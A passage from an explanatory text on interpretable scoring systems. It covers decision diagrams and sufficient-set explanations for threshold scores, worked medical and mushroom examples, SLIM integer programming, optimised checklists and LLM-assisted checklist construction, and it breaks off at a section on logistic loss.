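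The order of the questions also affects the size. For the score with points 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 8, asking about the largest points first takes eight nodes, and asking about the smallest first takes nine. The difference can be larger with more features, but n features have n! orders, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

*Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) gives a method that avoids the search by choosing each feature as it builds the diagram. The bound on the diagram's size is of order (n²/ρ⁴)·ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the margin divided by the sum of the weights, so a large ρ guarantees a small diagram. However, the method has to go through all 2ⁿ inputs, and the bound is loose for scores with small points. For majority of nine, ρ is 1/9 and the formula gives more than a million nodes, while the running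 total gives a diagram with 25.

Once the diagram is built, a program can count the inputs that get a yes, find features that never matter, and find how many answers would have to change to flip a given person's result, all in time proportional to the diagram's size. To check a rule against a score, the program can build a diagram for each with the questions in the same order, combine the diagrams, and count the inputs on which they disagree.

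### Sufficient sets for one person

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) explains one person's verdict without a diagram, by extending the largest-first method to features with any number of values. A feature's contribution to a yes is the number of points it gives this person minus the fewest it could give anyone. The method starts from the total with every feature at its least favourable value. It then restores the person's real values, largest contribution first, until the verdict is yes again. The restored features form a smallest sufficient set.

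The proof is a swapping argument. If a smallest sufficient set lacks the feature with the largest contribution, swapping that feature in for one of the members keeps the set the same size and doesn't lower its total, so the set is still sufficient. Repeating the swap for the next largest contribution, and so on, gives the set that the method picks.

The paper's example is a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the probabilities of separate pieces of evidence. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so with two possible answers the classifier is a thresholded score. The example predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from whether they like each of four stations. For a listener who likes only the first and third, the contributions to "young" are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49, and their sum must exceed 12.26. The first two add up to 12.33, so liking station 1 and not liking station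 2 are enough for the classifier to answer "young". Any sufficient set must include both, since leaving out either station brings the sum to 8.92 at most.

To list every sufficient set for a person, the method goes through the features in the same order and tries both including and excluding each one. It records a set as soon as the total is high enough, and abandons a branch when the remaining features cannot raise the total enough. Every recorded set is minimal, because the last feature added has the smallest contribution and the total fell short without it. After the initial sorting, the time between one set and the next grows only in proportion to the number of features.

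The list can be very long. Marques-Silva and colleagues ran the method on 94,174 cases from 37 datasets, stopping at a million sets per case, and found about 29,000 sets per case on average. No case took more than 12 seconds. An older program first compiles the whole classifier into a diagram, and it finished this step for only 9 of the 37 datasets within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. So one smallest explanation is easy to find and read, but a full list usually needs further summarising.

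They also used the full lists to evaluate Anchor and SHAP, two popular explanation tools that work by approximation. Both usually picked features that appear often in the sufficient sets, but in more than 2,000 cases Anchor's explanation included none of the most common features. There is little reason to accept this risk for a linear score, because the exact method finds one explanation in microseconds, while Anchor took 1.55 seconds on average and SHAP more than a minute and a half.

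Listing sufficient sets can also show that a complicated calculation is equivalent to a small score. Shih and colleagues describe a naive Bayes classifier for university admission with four features: work experience, good grades, a first application and a pass in the entrance exam. It combines eight error rates with a starting probability of 30%, and admits a student if the result is at least 50%. Its yes verdicts have three sufficient sets: experience and good grades; experience, a first application and an exam pass; and good grades, a first application and an exam pass. A score with 2 points each for experience and good grades, 1 point each for a first application and an exam pass, and a threshold of 4 gives the same verdict for all sixteen kinds of applicant.

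### The sleep apnea score

The points in the sleep apnea score are 4 each for age 60 or over and hypertension, 2 each for the two BMI features and −6 for being female, with a yes above 1. Two sexes, two age groups, hypertension or none, and three BMI bands make 24 possible inputs. Following the running total reduces them to eight questions:

| Line | Total so far | Question | If it holds | If not |
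|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Female? | go to 5 | go to 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 or over? | yes | go to 3 |
| 3 | 0 | Hypertension? | yes | go to 4 |
| 4 | 0 | BMI 30 or over? | yes | no |
| 5 | −6 | 60 or over? | go to 7 | go to 6 |
| 6 | −6 | Hypertension? | go to 8 | no |
| 7 | −2 | Hypertension? | yes | go to 8 |
| 8 | −2 | BMI 40 or over? | yes | no |

Lines 2 to 4 are the rule for men, an OR of three conditions. Lines 5 to 8 are the 2-of-3 rule for women. Line 8 is an example of the merging, because it applies to both older women without hypertension and younger women with it.

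The doctors' rule in words, which Ustun and Rudin print beside the score, agrees with the score for all 12 kinds of men. The rule misses women aged 60 or over with hypertension and a BMI under 40, who make up 2 of the 24 inputs, so it gives a yes on 14 inputs and the score gives a yes on 16.

Sufficient sets make it easy to see what went missing. Consider a man of 65 with hypertension and a BMI of 32. Being male adds 6 points compared with being a woman, his age adds 4, hypertension adds 4 and his BMI adds 2. The total is −6 when every feature has its least favourable value, so he needs 8 points to reach 2. Being male and 60 or over gives 10, which is enough. His other sufficient sets are male with hypertension, male with a BMI of 30 or over, and 60 or over with hypertension.

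The last of these does not mention sex, so it settles the verdict for women too. Across all patients the score has six sufficient sets for a yes, and each is a pair:

- male, with any one of age 60 or over, hypertension, or a BMI of 30 or over
- a BMI of 40 or over, with either age 60 or over or hypertension
- age 60 or over, with hypertension

The printed rule covers the first five pairs but omits the sixth. The omission matters in practice because hypertension is common among women over 60. Using the 2-of-3 rule for women would correct it and keep the rule about the same length.

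The same check is informative for two competing scores in the paper, which standard methods (the lasso and the elastic net) produced from the same patient records. The lasso score gives 0.13 for snoring, 0.12 for hypertension and −0.26 for being female, and the result is a yes if the total is above 0.17. A man needs both snoring and hypertension to pass. A woman with both totals −0.01, so no woman can get a yes. The score is therefore an AND of three conditions: male, snores, has hypertension.

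The elastic net score adds 0.03 for snoring and 0.02 for hypertension, subtracts 0.09 for being female, and predicts apnea when the total is above 0.02. Snoring is enough for a man to get a yes, and again no woman can get one. A man with hypertension who does not snore is exactly at the threshold, so the two printed decimals are too few to tell whether he gets a yes. Ustun and Rudin rejected both scores for detecting too few cases of apnea. One cause is that both scores miss every woman who has it.

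### The mushroom score

Ustun and Rudin's paper also has a score for telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, which made no errors in cross-validation. It gives 4 points for a green spore print, 2 for a grooved stalk surface above the ring, 2 for growing in clusters, −2 for broad gills, and −4 if the mushroom has no smell or smells of almond or anise. The paper classifies a mushroom as poisonous if its total is above 3.

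That threshold cannot be right. A foul-smelling mushroom with none of the other features scores 0, or −2 if its gills are broad, and would be classified as edible. But a rule list in the same paper includes a rule that classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has any smell other than almond or anise. That rule covers 3,796 of the 8,124 mushrooms, with a confidence that rounds to 100%.

A missing minus sign in the threshold would explain the problem. The highest whole-number threshold that classifies every bad-smelling mushroom as poisonous is −3. The paper's notation also supports this explanation. Its fitted formula for sleep apnea ends in "− 1", which becomes "above 1" in the printed table, so a formula ending in "+ 3" should become "above −3".

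With the threshold at −3, a bad smell settles the verdict by itself, because the lowest total such a mushroom can have is −2. For the others, it helps to replace −2 for broad gills with +2 for narrow ones. They then need 4 points from green spores (4), a grooved stalk (2), clusters (2) and narrow gills (2). A mushroom is therefore poisonous if any of these holds:

- it smells of something other than almond or anise
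- its spore print is green
- at least two of these hold: grooved stalk surface above the ring, clustered growth, narrow gills

This is two lines of a decision list followed by a 2-of-3 rule. If we record smell only as bad or not bad, the five features have 32 combinations. The corrected score classifies 28 of them as poisonous, compared with only 9 under the printed threshold.

Another table in the paper seems to have its prediction reversed. It gives an M-of-N rule for breast biopsies that predicts a benign tumour if at least five of eight measurements are 3 or higher. But doctors graded each measurement in that dataset from 1 (closest to normal) to 10 (most abnormal), so the rule makes sense only if it predicts cancer. Errors like these are easy to miss in a table of points, but working through one or two cases is enough to reveal them.

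### The stroke score with a point for sex

CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the successor to CHADS₂, gives 1 point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease, age 65 to 74 and female sex. It gives 2 points for age 75 or over and 2 for an earlier stroke, transient ischaemic attack or embolism. Before 2024, European guidelines recommended an anticoagulant for men with at least 2 points and women with at least 3, and advised doctors to consider one for men with 1 point and women with 2.

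The higher cut-off for women exactly cancels their extra point, so the sex point never changes a verdict. A woman reaches 3 when her other conditions are worth at least 2 points, which is also what a man needs. The lower cut-offs, 2 for women and 1 for men, work the same way. The sex point would matter if a clinic used a single cut-off of 2 for everyone, because women whose other conditions are worth exactly 1 point would then get a yes and men with the same conditions would get a no.

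The European Society of Cardiology's *2024 ESC Guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation* removed the point for female sex, shortening the score to CHA₂DS₂-VA. According to MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, the new advice is to prescribe an anticoagulant at a score of 2 or more and consider one at 1, regardless of sex. Nobody's recommendation changes, because the separate cut-offs for men and women were removed along with the point.

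A stated reason for the change was that including gender complicated clinical practice for professionals and patients, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. Experts interviewed for the article also said there was too little evidence to know whether being transgender or taking sex hormones affects the risk of stroke. Isabelle Van Gelder, who chaired the guideline's task force, called the change "an enormous simplification" in Medicom's conference report, *guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation*, and expected doctors to follow the recommendations more closely.

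The arithmetic supports the complaint about complexity, because a total of 2 under the old score meant "prescribe" for a man and "consider" for a woman, so reading the total required knowing the patient's sex. Dan and Martinez-Rubio nevertheless report in *The 2024 European Society of Cardiology Atrial Fibrillation Guidelines* that the decision was controversial. Checking verdicts does not show whether women have more strokes than men with the same conditions. If they do, the point for female sex could still belong in an estimate of risk, even though it does not affect treatment.

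At a cut-off of 2, CHA₂DS₂-VA is equivalent to a short rule: prescribe if the patient is 75 or over or has had a stroke, transient ischaemic attack or embolism, or if at least two of the other five conditions hold, one of which is being 65 to 74.

The rule for not prescribing is even shorter. Three age bands and five yes-or-no conditions make 96 kinds of patient, and 90 of them reach 2 points. The remaining six are:

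| Patient | Total | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65, none of the conditions | 0 | no anticoagulant |
| Under 65, exactly one of heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and vascular disease (four kinds) | 1 | consider |
| 65 to 74, none of the conditions | 1 | consider |

Dan and Martinez-Rubio point out that the guideline excludes only patients with a score of 0 from treatment. One of the 96 combinations of features gives that score, but more than 1 in 96 real patients have it, because many of the combinations are rare.

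### When the data make the weights unnecessary

A simple rule that is not equivalent to a score can still agree with it on most of the cases that occur. Simsek (2013), in *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics*, looked for this in 51 real datasets. The task was to compare two objects, such as two houses, and choose the one with the higher value on some measure, such as price. A linear rule works out a score for each object and picks the higher one. There are three situations in which a person can reach the same choice with less information:

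- **Dominance.** One object is at least as good on every feature, so it wins whatever the positive weights are.
- **Cumulative dominance.** With the features sorted from most to least important, one object is never behind in the running count of features that hold. It then wins with any positive weights in that order.
- **Noncompensatoriness.** The most important feature on which the objects differ outweighs all the later differences combined. A person can go down the list and stop at the first difference.

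The clinic's heart-check score gives 3 points for high blood pressure and 2 each for age and smoking. Its eight kinds of patient form 28 pairs. In 19 pairs, one patient has all the conditions of the other and at least one more, so that patient has the higher total by dominance. In another 8, the order of the points is enough to show which patient's total is at least as high. The size of the points matters only when comparing a patient who has only high blood pressure (3 points) with an older smoker who doesn't have it (4 points).

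Simsek found that all three situations are common in the 51 datasets, and that some simple rules can therefore be as accurate as the linear rule while using less information. But in comments published with the paper, a reviewer for the NeurIPS conference took its use of approximate dominance as a sign that the exact conditions often fail, and noted that a looser condition applies more often and seems accurate enough to help.

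The results do not show how many scores are equivalent to a short rule. They concern choices between pairs of objects, whereas a score with a threshold has to classify each object correctly on its own. They also depend on which objects appear in the data, whereas equivalence has to hold for every possible input. In *On Learning Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek and Buckmann (2017) went on to study how such simple rules change as more training examples arrive. They propose a family of rules that includes both tallying, which gives every feature one point, and lexicographic rules, which check features in order and stop at the first that decides. They studied how to learn these rules and did not replicate the 2013 study.

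## Learning a score that gives a verdict

Most older medical scores use points set by judgement or by rounding a regression formula. A computer can instead search directly for a small set of whole-number points that gives the fewest wrong verdicts on past cases. Ustun and Rudin's Supersparse Linear Integer Model (SLIM) does this, and it produced the sleep apnea and mushroom scores.

### What SLIM minimises

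SLIM starts from N past cases with known answers. It chooses points and a threshold that make the following sum as small as possible:

share of cases the score gets wrong + C₀ × model size + ε × sum of the points, ignoring signs

The points must come from a fixed set, usually the whole numbers from −10 to 10. The threshold carries no penalty and can take a wider range of values.

The 0-1 loss is the share of cases the score gets wrong. With N cases, each mistake adds 1/N to the loss, however far the total is from the threshold, so one very unusual record cannot have an outsized effect on the points.

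C₀ is the most accuracy that SLIM will give up to remove a feature. At C₀ = 0.01, a feature has to prevent at least one mistake per hundred cases to stay. If C₀ is below 1/(NP), where P is the number of available features, the total penalty for using every feature is smaller than the penalty for one mistake. Among the scores that the allowed points permit, SLIM then returns the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training cases, and uses the number of features only to break ties.

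The ε term breaks any remaining ties in favor of smaller points. For example, points of 1 and 1 can give the same verdicts as points of 2 and 2, but they have a smaller sum. ε must be small enough that the penalty on the largest possible sum of points is less than the penalty for either one mistake or one feature. With 100 cases, three features, points up to 10 and C₀ = 0.04, ε must be below 0.01/30, or about 0.0003.

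Ustun and Rudin describe this term as a way to remove common factors, yet the sleep apnea points (4, 4, 2, 2 and −6) are all even, and so are the mushroom points. The factor of 2 remains because SLIM's threshold must be a whole number, and a total exactly on the threshold counts as a mistake whatever the true answer is. If the sleep apnea points were halved, the threshold would have to lie between 0 and 1, where there is no whole number. A person adding by hand can still use 2, 2, 1, 1 and −3, and answer yes at 1 or more.

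### Raising the price of a feature

Suppose the heart-check clinic has records of 100 past patients:

| Conditions | Developed heart disease | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 |
| 60 or over only | 2 | 10 |
| Smoker only | 1 | 9 |
| High blood pressure only | 3 | 11 |
| 60 or over, smoker | 3 | 1 |
| 60 or over, high blood pressure | 17 | 2 |
| Smoker, high blood pressure | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 8 | 0 |

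The best score with all three features is the 2-of-3 rule, which makes 10 mistakes. The best with two features requires both age and high blood pressure, and makes 13. The best single feature is age, with 19 mistakes. Inviting nobody makes 36. Leaving out the negligible ε term, SLIM's sum comes to:

| Score | C₀ = 0.01 | C₀ = 0.04 | C₀ = 0.10 | C₀ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
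| Age and high blood pressure | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Age only | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Invite nobody | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The smallest entry in each column moves down one row at a time. Smoking drops out once C₀ passes 0.03, because including it prevents only three mistakes in a hundred. High blood pressure drops out at 0.06 and age at 0.17.

### The integer program

A person can compare all the options when there are three features, but with thirty there are far too many. SLIM therefore writes the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and passes it to a commercial solver.

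Let yᵢ be +1 if case i is a true yes and −1 if it is a true no. Let λⱼ be the points for feature j and λ₀ the threshold with its sign reversed. The total for case i is then sᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁xᵢ₁ + … + λₚxᵢₚ, and the score says yes when sᵢ is positive. The program minimises

(1/N)·(ψ₁ + … + ψ_N) + the sum over all features of (C₀αⱼ + εβⱼ)

subject to these constraints:

- Mᵢψᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢsᵢ for every case
- −Λⱼαⱼ ≤ λⱼ ≤ Λⱼαⱼ for every feature
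- −βⱼ ≤ λⱼ ≤ βⱼ for every feature
- every λⱼ is in the allowed set, and every ψᵢ and αⱼ is 0 or 1

ψᵢ is a loss indicator. If case i is on the wrong side of the threshold, the right-hand side of its constraint is positive, which forces ψᵢ to be 1. If the case is on the correct side, ψᵢ can be 0, and minimising the sum makes it 0. With yes-or-no features, γ can be any number between 0 and 1. αⱼ is an on-off switch for a feature: when it is 0, the points must be 0, and when it is 1, they can be anything up to the largest allowed size Λⱼ. βⱼ equals the size of the points.

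The constant Mᵢ has to be large enough that setting ψᵢ to 1 satisfies the constraint however bad the score is. Because the points have a limit, the program can calculate the smallest constant that works. Suppose the clinic limits the points and λ₀ to values from −10 to 10, and γ is 1. For a patient with all three conditions whose true answer is yes, the worst total is −40, so Mᵢ = 41. For a patient with none of the conditions, the worst total is −10, so Mᵢ = 11.

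Small constants help a solver rule out candidate scores. The solver first solves an easier version in which the indicators may be fractions, and uses the result as a lower bound on what any actual score can achieve. In the easier version, the patient with all three conditions and a total of −1, who should get a yes, counts as only 2/41 of a mistake. If the constant were a million, the patient would count as 0.000002 of a mistake. The lower bound would then be close to zero, and the solver could rule out almost no candidate scores.

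### Why an L1 penalty gives a different score

The lasso is the most common way to get a linear formula with few features. It penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 norm) instead of the number of non-zero weights (the L0 norm), because L1 penalties are easy to optimise. SLIM's ε term is also an L1 penalty, but it is much smaller than the lasso's and does not affect accuracy or model size.

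Suppose, for example, that a feature's best weight without a penalty is a positive number a, and that changing it to w adds ½(w − a)² to the loss. With an L1 penalty of 0.5 per unit of weight, the best weight becomes a − 0.5, or zero if a is below 0.5. With a fixed penalty of 0.5 for any nonzero weight, the best weight stays at a, or becomes zero if a is below 1.

| Weight without penalty | With L1 penalty | With flat fee |
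|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Both penalties drop the weakest feature, but the L1 penalty also shrinks the weights of the two it keeps. The penalties can select different features, too. Suppose one formula gives 6 points to a single feature, another gives 2 points to each of two features, and both fit the data equally well. The L1 penalty favours the formula with two features, since its points total 4 instead of 6, while the flat penalty per feature favours the formula with one.

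In the sleep apnea project, for example, the lasso kept snoring and dropped age and BMI, while SLIM did the opposite. The lasso needed at least eight features to detect as many cases as SLIM did with five. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because the lasso also minimizes a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes.

### Adding practical requirements

The indicators make it easy to add requirements, since most of them become one extra line in the program:

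| Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| At most five features | α₁ + … + αₚ ≤ 5 |
| At most 20% false positives | sum of ψᵢ over the true no cases ≤ 0.2 × number of true no cases |
| Hypertension never lowers the score | λ for hypertension ≥ 0 |
| Never both sex columns | α for male + α for female ≤ 1 |
| Heart attack and hypertension only if stroke is included | α for heart attack + α for hypertension ≤ 2 × α for stroke |

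The doctors on the sleep apnea project asked for at most five features, at most 20% false positives, and coefficient signs that agreed with known risk factors. They had records of 1,922 patients with 33 yes-or-no features, and 77% of the patients had apnea. Ustun and Rudin counted one missed case as heavily as all possible false alarms together. This weighting alone would favour a score that flags nearly everyone. The 20% limit prevents this, so the result is the score that finds the most cases within it.

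After an hour of computing, SLIM had a score that met all the requirements on the training data. In ten-fold cross-validation, which tests each model on patients left out of its training, it detected 61.4% of apnea cases. Ustun and Rudin also tried 39,000 settings of the lasso, of which 4.8% met the requirements, and the best of these detected 29.3%. A regression with 30 features and unrestricted weights detected 66.0% at a similar false-positive rate, about five percentage points more than SLIM, but doctors could work out SLIM's score by hand.

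However, the constraint covers only the training patients. On patients left out of training, the false-positive rate averaged 20.9% and ranged from 15.0% to 30.4% across the ten tests.

SLIM can also handle soft preferences. If doctors prefer feature A to feature B, they can raise B's penalty, C₀, by 0.02, so that B replaces A only if it improves accuracy by more than two percentage points. Penalties can also account for missing data. If 5% of patients have no recorded value for a feature, adding 0.05 to its C₀ means the feature must improve accuracy by an additional five percentage points to be included, which offsets the guesses used to fill in the missing values.

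### How fine the points must be

Restricting points to small whole numbers might cost accuracy. Ustun and Rudin prove that it costs nothing on the training cases if the range is wide enough. Take any linear classifier with real-valued weights ρ. Let X be the length of the longest input vector, P the number of weights, and m the smallest distance of any training case from the classifier's boundary, |ρ·x|/‖ρ‖. If whole-number points can go up to

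Λ > X√P / (2m),

then some whole-number score makes no more mistakes on the training cases.

The proof scales ρ to length 1 and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 1/Λ. Each weight moves by at most 1/(2Λ), so the weight vector moves by at most √P/(2Λ), and the total for any case moves by at most X√P/(2Λ). The condition on Λ makes this less than m, so no case crosses the boundary. Multiplying the rounded weights by Λ gives whole numbers.

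The guarantee can require a larger range than necessary. For the clinic's points of 2, 2 and 3 with a threshold of 3.5, it requires a range up to 22, counting the threshold as a fourth weight, but points of 2, 2 and 2 with a threshold of 3 give the same verdicts. The case closest to the boundary determines the bound. A second result shows that ignoring the k − 1 closest cases allows a smaller range, with at most k − 1 extra mistakes.

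This is consistent with the earlier proof that almost every twenty-feature score needs a weight of about 26,000 or more to ensure agreement on all million or so combinations of features. The theorem here concerns only the cases in the training data.

### Fewer allowed scores, a tighter guarantee

A small set of allowed scores has an advantage on new cases. If a set contains |L| scores, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every score in it satisfies

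true error ≤ training error + √((ln|L| + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)).

The last term is the most by which training error can understate true error, provided that the new cases come from the same population. It grows with the number of allowed scores because a larger set offers more chances for one of them to fit the training data by luck. With the 1,922 patients and 33 features of the sleep apnea data, and a probability of 95%, the formula gives:

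| Allowed scores | How many | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Points from −10 to 10, any number of features | about 10⁴⁶ | 16.8 |
| The same points, at most five features | about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 9.6 |
| M-of-N rules with at most five conditions | about 1.4 million | 6.7 |

(The first two rows allow thresholds from −100 to 100, as the project did.)

A tighter guarantee makes the training error a more reliable guide to the error on new data. It does not make a score more accurate, because a smaller set of scores may not contain one with low training error.

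C₀ also shrinks the set. Ustun and Rudin show that the best score never uses more than 1/C₀ features, since the penalty for using more would exceed the loss from getting every case wrong. The limit can be halved, because a score with no features can give everyone the more common answer, which is wrong at most half the time. At C₀ = 0.05, the best score has at most ten features.

### Points of 0 and 1

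If the program allows only 0 and 1 as points, every score it can return is an M-of-N rule over the features it selects. Ustun and Rudin describe this version briefly, and *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists* (Zhang, Ustun and colleagues, 2021) develops it into a method for medical checklists.

Their program has an on-off variable for each possible item, a variable for M, and a mistake indicator for each patient. For a patient who should get a yes, the indicator must be 1 if fewer than M items hold. For a patient who should get a no, it must be 1 if M or more hold. A patient who should get a no and has exactly M − 1 items is therefore classified correctly, so the program does not need the doubled points that SLIM uses. Among equally accurate checklists, it returns the one with the fewest items. If several remain, it returns the one with the smallest M, because a user can stop as soon as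 M items hold.

The program can also choose cut-offs. The user supplies several candidate columns instead of a single one such as "BMI 30 or over", and a constraint allows at most one of them in the checklist.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on seven medical datasets, with at most eight items and an hour of computing. They repeated cases from the rarer outcome until the two outcomes were equally common, so guessing would give an error of 50%. They compared it with unit weighting, an older shortcut that fits a regression, keeps only the signs of the weights and gives every remaining item one point:

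| Prediction | Optimised checklist, test error % | Unit weighting | Logistic regression, all features | Optimality gap % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD diagnosis | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock | 22.6 | 23.0 | 21.6 | 83.2 |
| Death after kidney failure | 33.8 | 37.9 | 30.9 | 82.4 |
| Death in hospital | 29.2 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 80.4 |
| PTSD diagnosis | 8.7 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 66.5 |
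| Readmission within 30 days | 33.9 | 34.2 | 33.0 | 73.4 |
| Heart disease | 16.7 | 16.1 | 17.6 | 54.5 |

The optimised checklists beat unit weighting on six of the seven datasets, though often by little. They did about four percentage points worse than a regression on all the features at predicting deaths in hospital, and only slightly worse at predicting readmission.

The optimality gap measures how much improvement the solver has not ruled out. It is 1 minus the ratio of the solver's lower bound on mistakes to the number of mistakes made by the best checklist found. The heart disease checklist had a training error of 13.6% and a gap of 54.5%, so a checklist with an error as low as 6.2% might exist. Only the ADHD checklist has a gap of zero, which proves that no candidate checklist is better. The other six may not be optimal, despite the paper's title.

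#### A shorter PTSD questionnaire

On the PCL-5 questionnaire for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients rate 20 symptoms in four groups. A provisional diagnosis requires a rating of "moderately" or higher on at least 1 of the 5 symptoms in the first group, 1 of 2 in the second, 2 of 7 in the third and 2 of 6 in the fourth. The provisional diagnosis is therefore an AND of four M-of-N rules.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a single M-of-N rule that used at most eight questions, gave nearly the same diagnoses as the full questionnaire, and missed at most 5% of positive cases. They found a 4-of-8 checklist that agreed with the full questionnaire for 90.9% of the patients held back for testing. The checklist missed 6.3% of the positive cases in that group, slightly over the limit it had met in training.

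#### Fairness limits

Constraints can also limit differences between groups of patients. On the kidney failure data, the first checklist had very different false-positive rates across six groups defined by sex and race. The team added constraints that kept every difference in the training data to at most 15 percentage points. The largest difference fell from 24.3 to 13.9 points in training. On held-back patients it fell from 54.5 to 38.3 points, still far above the limit. These last two figures are rough because there were only about 340 held-back patients across the six groups.

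### Checklists built with language-model agents

An integer program can only choose from the columns someone gives it. Useful medical conditions often combine measurements, such as a ratio of two blood tests or a fall from a patient's best result. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, estimate that 50 measurements can give more than seven trillion such conditions, far too many to list. Their system, AgentScore, uses a language model to suggest them:

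1. The model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, receives a description of the task and summary statistics, but no individual patient records. It proposes yes-or-no conditions in a few fixed formats, such as cut-offs, ranges, ratios, changes over time and short combinations with AND or OR.
2. Ordinary code tests each condition on patient data. It discards conditions that predict the outcome poorly on their own (an area under the ROC curve below 0.60) and those that mostly pick out the same patients as an earlier one.
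3. A second agent rejects conditions that make no medical sense.
4. A third agent assembles a checklist of up to six conditions, each worth one point, and revises it after seeing how well it performs. Code then sets the threshold.

The result is an M-of-N rule whose items may be small rules. One run takes up to about 220 language model calls and costs roughly a dollar. People can use the finished checklist without a computer.

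Across eight hospital prediction tasks, AgentScore's average area under the ROC curve was 0.71. Logistic regression reached 0.72 and a small decision tree 0.73. Two methods for learning whole-number scores, FasterRisk and RiskSLIM, reached 0.68 and 0.66, and the program of Zhang and colleagues reached 0.62. The comparison limited FasterRisk and RiskSLIM to points of −1, 0 and 1, so it does not show how they would do with larger points.

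The results for the individual tasks suggest a reason for the low average of Zhang and colleagues' program:

| Task | Patients with the outcome | AgentScore | Zhang and colleagues' program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, heart failure | 5.0% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Death, atrial fibrillation | 5.4% | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Start of drugs to raise blood pressure | 10.7% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Acute kidney injury | 13.4% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
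| More than 3 days in intensive care | 25.3% | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| More than 5 days in hospital, chronic lung disease | 42.0% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| More than 5 days in hospital, lung cancer | 44.6% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| More than 7 days in hospital, pneumonia | 46.2% | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The integer program did better on all three tasks with nearly balanced outcomes and worse on the other five, as one would expect from a method that minimises mistakes. If 5% of patients die, predicting that nobody will die is wrong only 5% of the time, so minimising mistakes does little to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their own tests by balancing the outcomes first. If the comparison did not do this, it understates how well their method can perform.

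Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also ran the integer program on the conditions AgentScore generated, and it averaged 0.65. These conditions therefore account for only part of AgentScore's lead. The checks on the data mattered a great deal, since a language model that wrote checklists without them averaged 0.59.

Some AgentScore checklists contain hidden weights. One for predicting death in people with cystic fibrosis uses FEV₁, the amount of air a person can breathe out in one second, as a percentage of the expected value. It gives one point for each of these, and two points mean high risk:

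- FEV₁ has fallen by at least 15% from the best value in five years
- FEV₁ is 50% or less
- FEV₁ is 30% or less
- the patient had at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

Anyone with an FEV₁ of 30% or less also meets the 50% condition, so they get two points from FEV₁ alone. The checklist is therefore equivalent to "FEV₁ of 30% or less, or at least two of the other three conditions". This has the same form as CHADS₂ at its usual threshold, where an earlier stroke is worth two points.

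In tests on patients from other institutions, AgentScore's checklists predicted deaths better than the existing clinical scores and guidelines in the comparison. The integer program's checklists did slightly better than AgentScore's on deaths in intensive care (0.76 against 0.74), but worse than guessing on the cystic fibrosis data (0.45, against 0.50 for guessing and 0.60 for AgentScore).

The team also asked 18 clinicians to compare AgentScore's checklists with FasterRisk scores, assuming equal accuracy. In 71% of comparisons, they thought the checklist would be easier to use at the bedside. Their comments mention FasterRisk points such as +3 and +5, which the accuracy comparison did not allow. The survey measured the clinicians' preferences, not their speed or errors.

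### Hard problems and early stopping

Finding the best sparse score is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every dataset. But Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that solvers for this kind of problem have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

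In practice, users set a time limit and take the best score found. When Ustun and Rudin gave SLIM's solver ten minutes per problem, it proved that all its scores were optimal on four of eight datasets. One of the other four had only three features, so having few features does not guarantee a quick proof. A score without a proof may still be optimal, but users cannot tell from the score itself.

A program can discard some training cases without changing the answer, which makes the problem easier to solve. For each case, it solves a simpler version of the problem that allows fractions and forces the case to get the opposite of its original verdict. If even the best solution to this version is worse than a score already in hand, every optimal score must give the case its original verdict. The case then adds the same amount to every remaining candidate's mistakes, so the program can drop it.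 On a bankruptcy dataset, this removed more than 40% of the cases when the score in hand was the trivial one with no points, and more than 80% when it was a good one.

The choice of yes-or-no features also limits the result. If the data contain only "BMI 30 or over", no solver can find that 35 would have been a better cut-off. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, offering four cut-offs per measurement instead of one lowered the training error on six of seven datasets and the test error on five. Other programs choose the cut-offs as part of the search. *Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2024) describes one by Makhija and colleagues (2022) that learns checklists, and Vidal and Ferry describe one by Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio (2024) that learns scores. But more candidate cut-offs make the search larger, and Zhang and colleagues warn that allowing every possible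 cut-off may produce a checklist that fits the training patients too closely.

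## Learning a score that gives a probability

SLIM minimizes the number of wrong predictions, so its totals don't indicate probabilities. If ten patients have the same features and three of them develop heart disease, a score that predicts no disease for all ten makes three mistakes, whether it puts their risk at 30% or 1%. Training a risk score requires an error measure that distinguishes these two estimates.

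### The logistic loss

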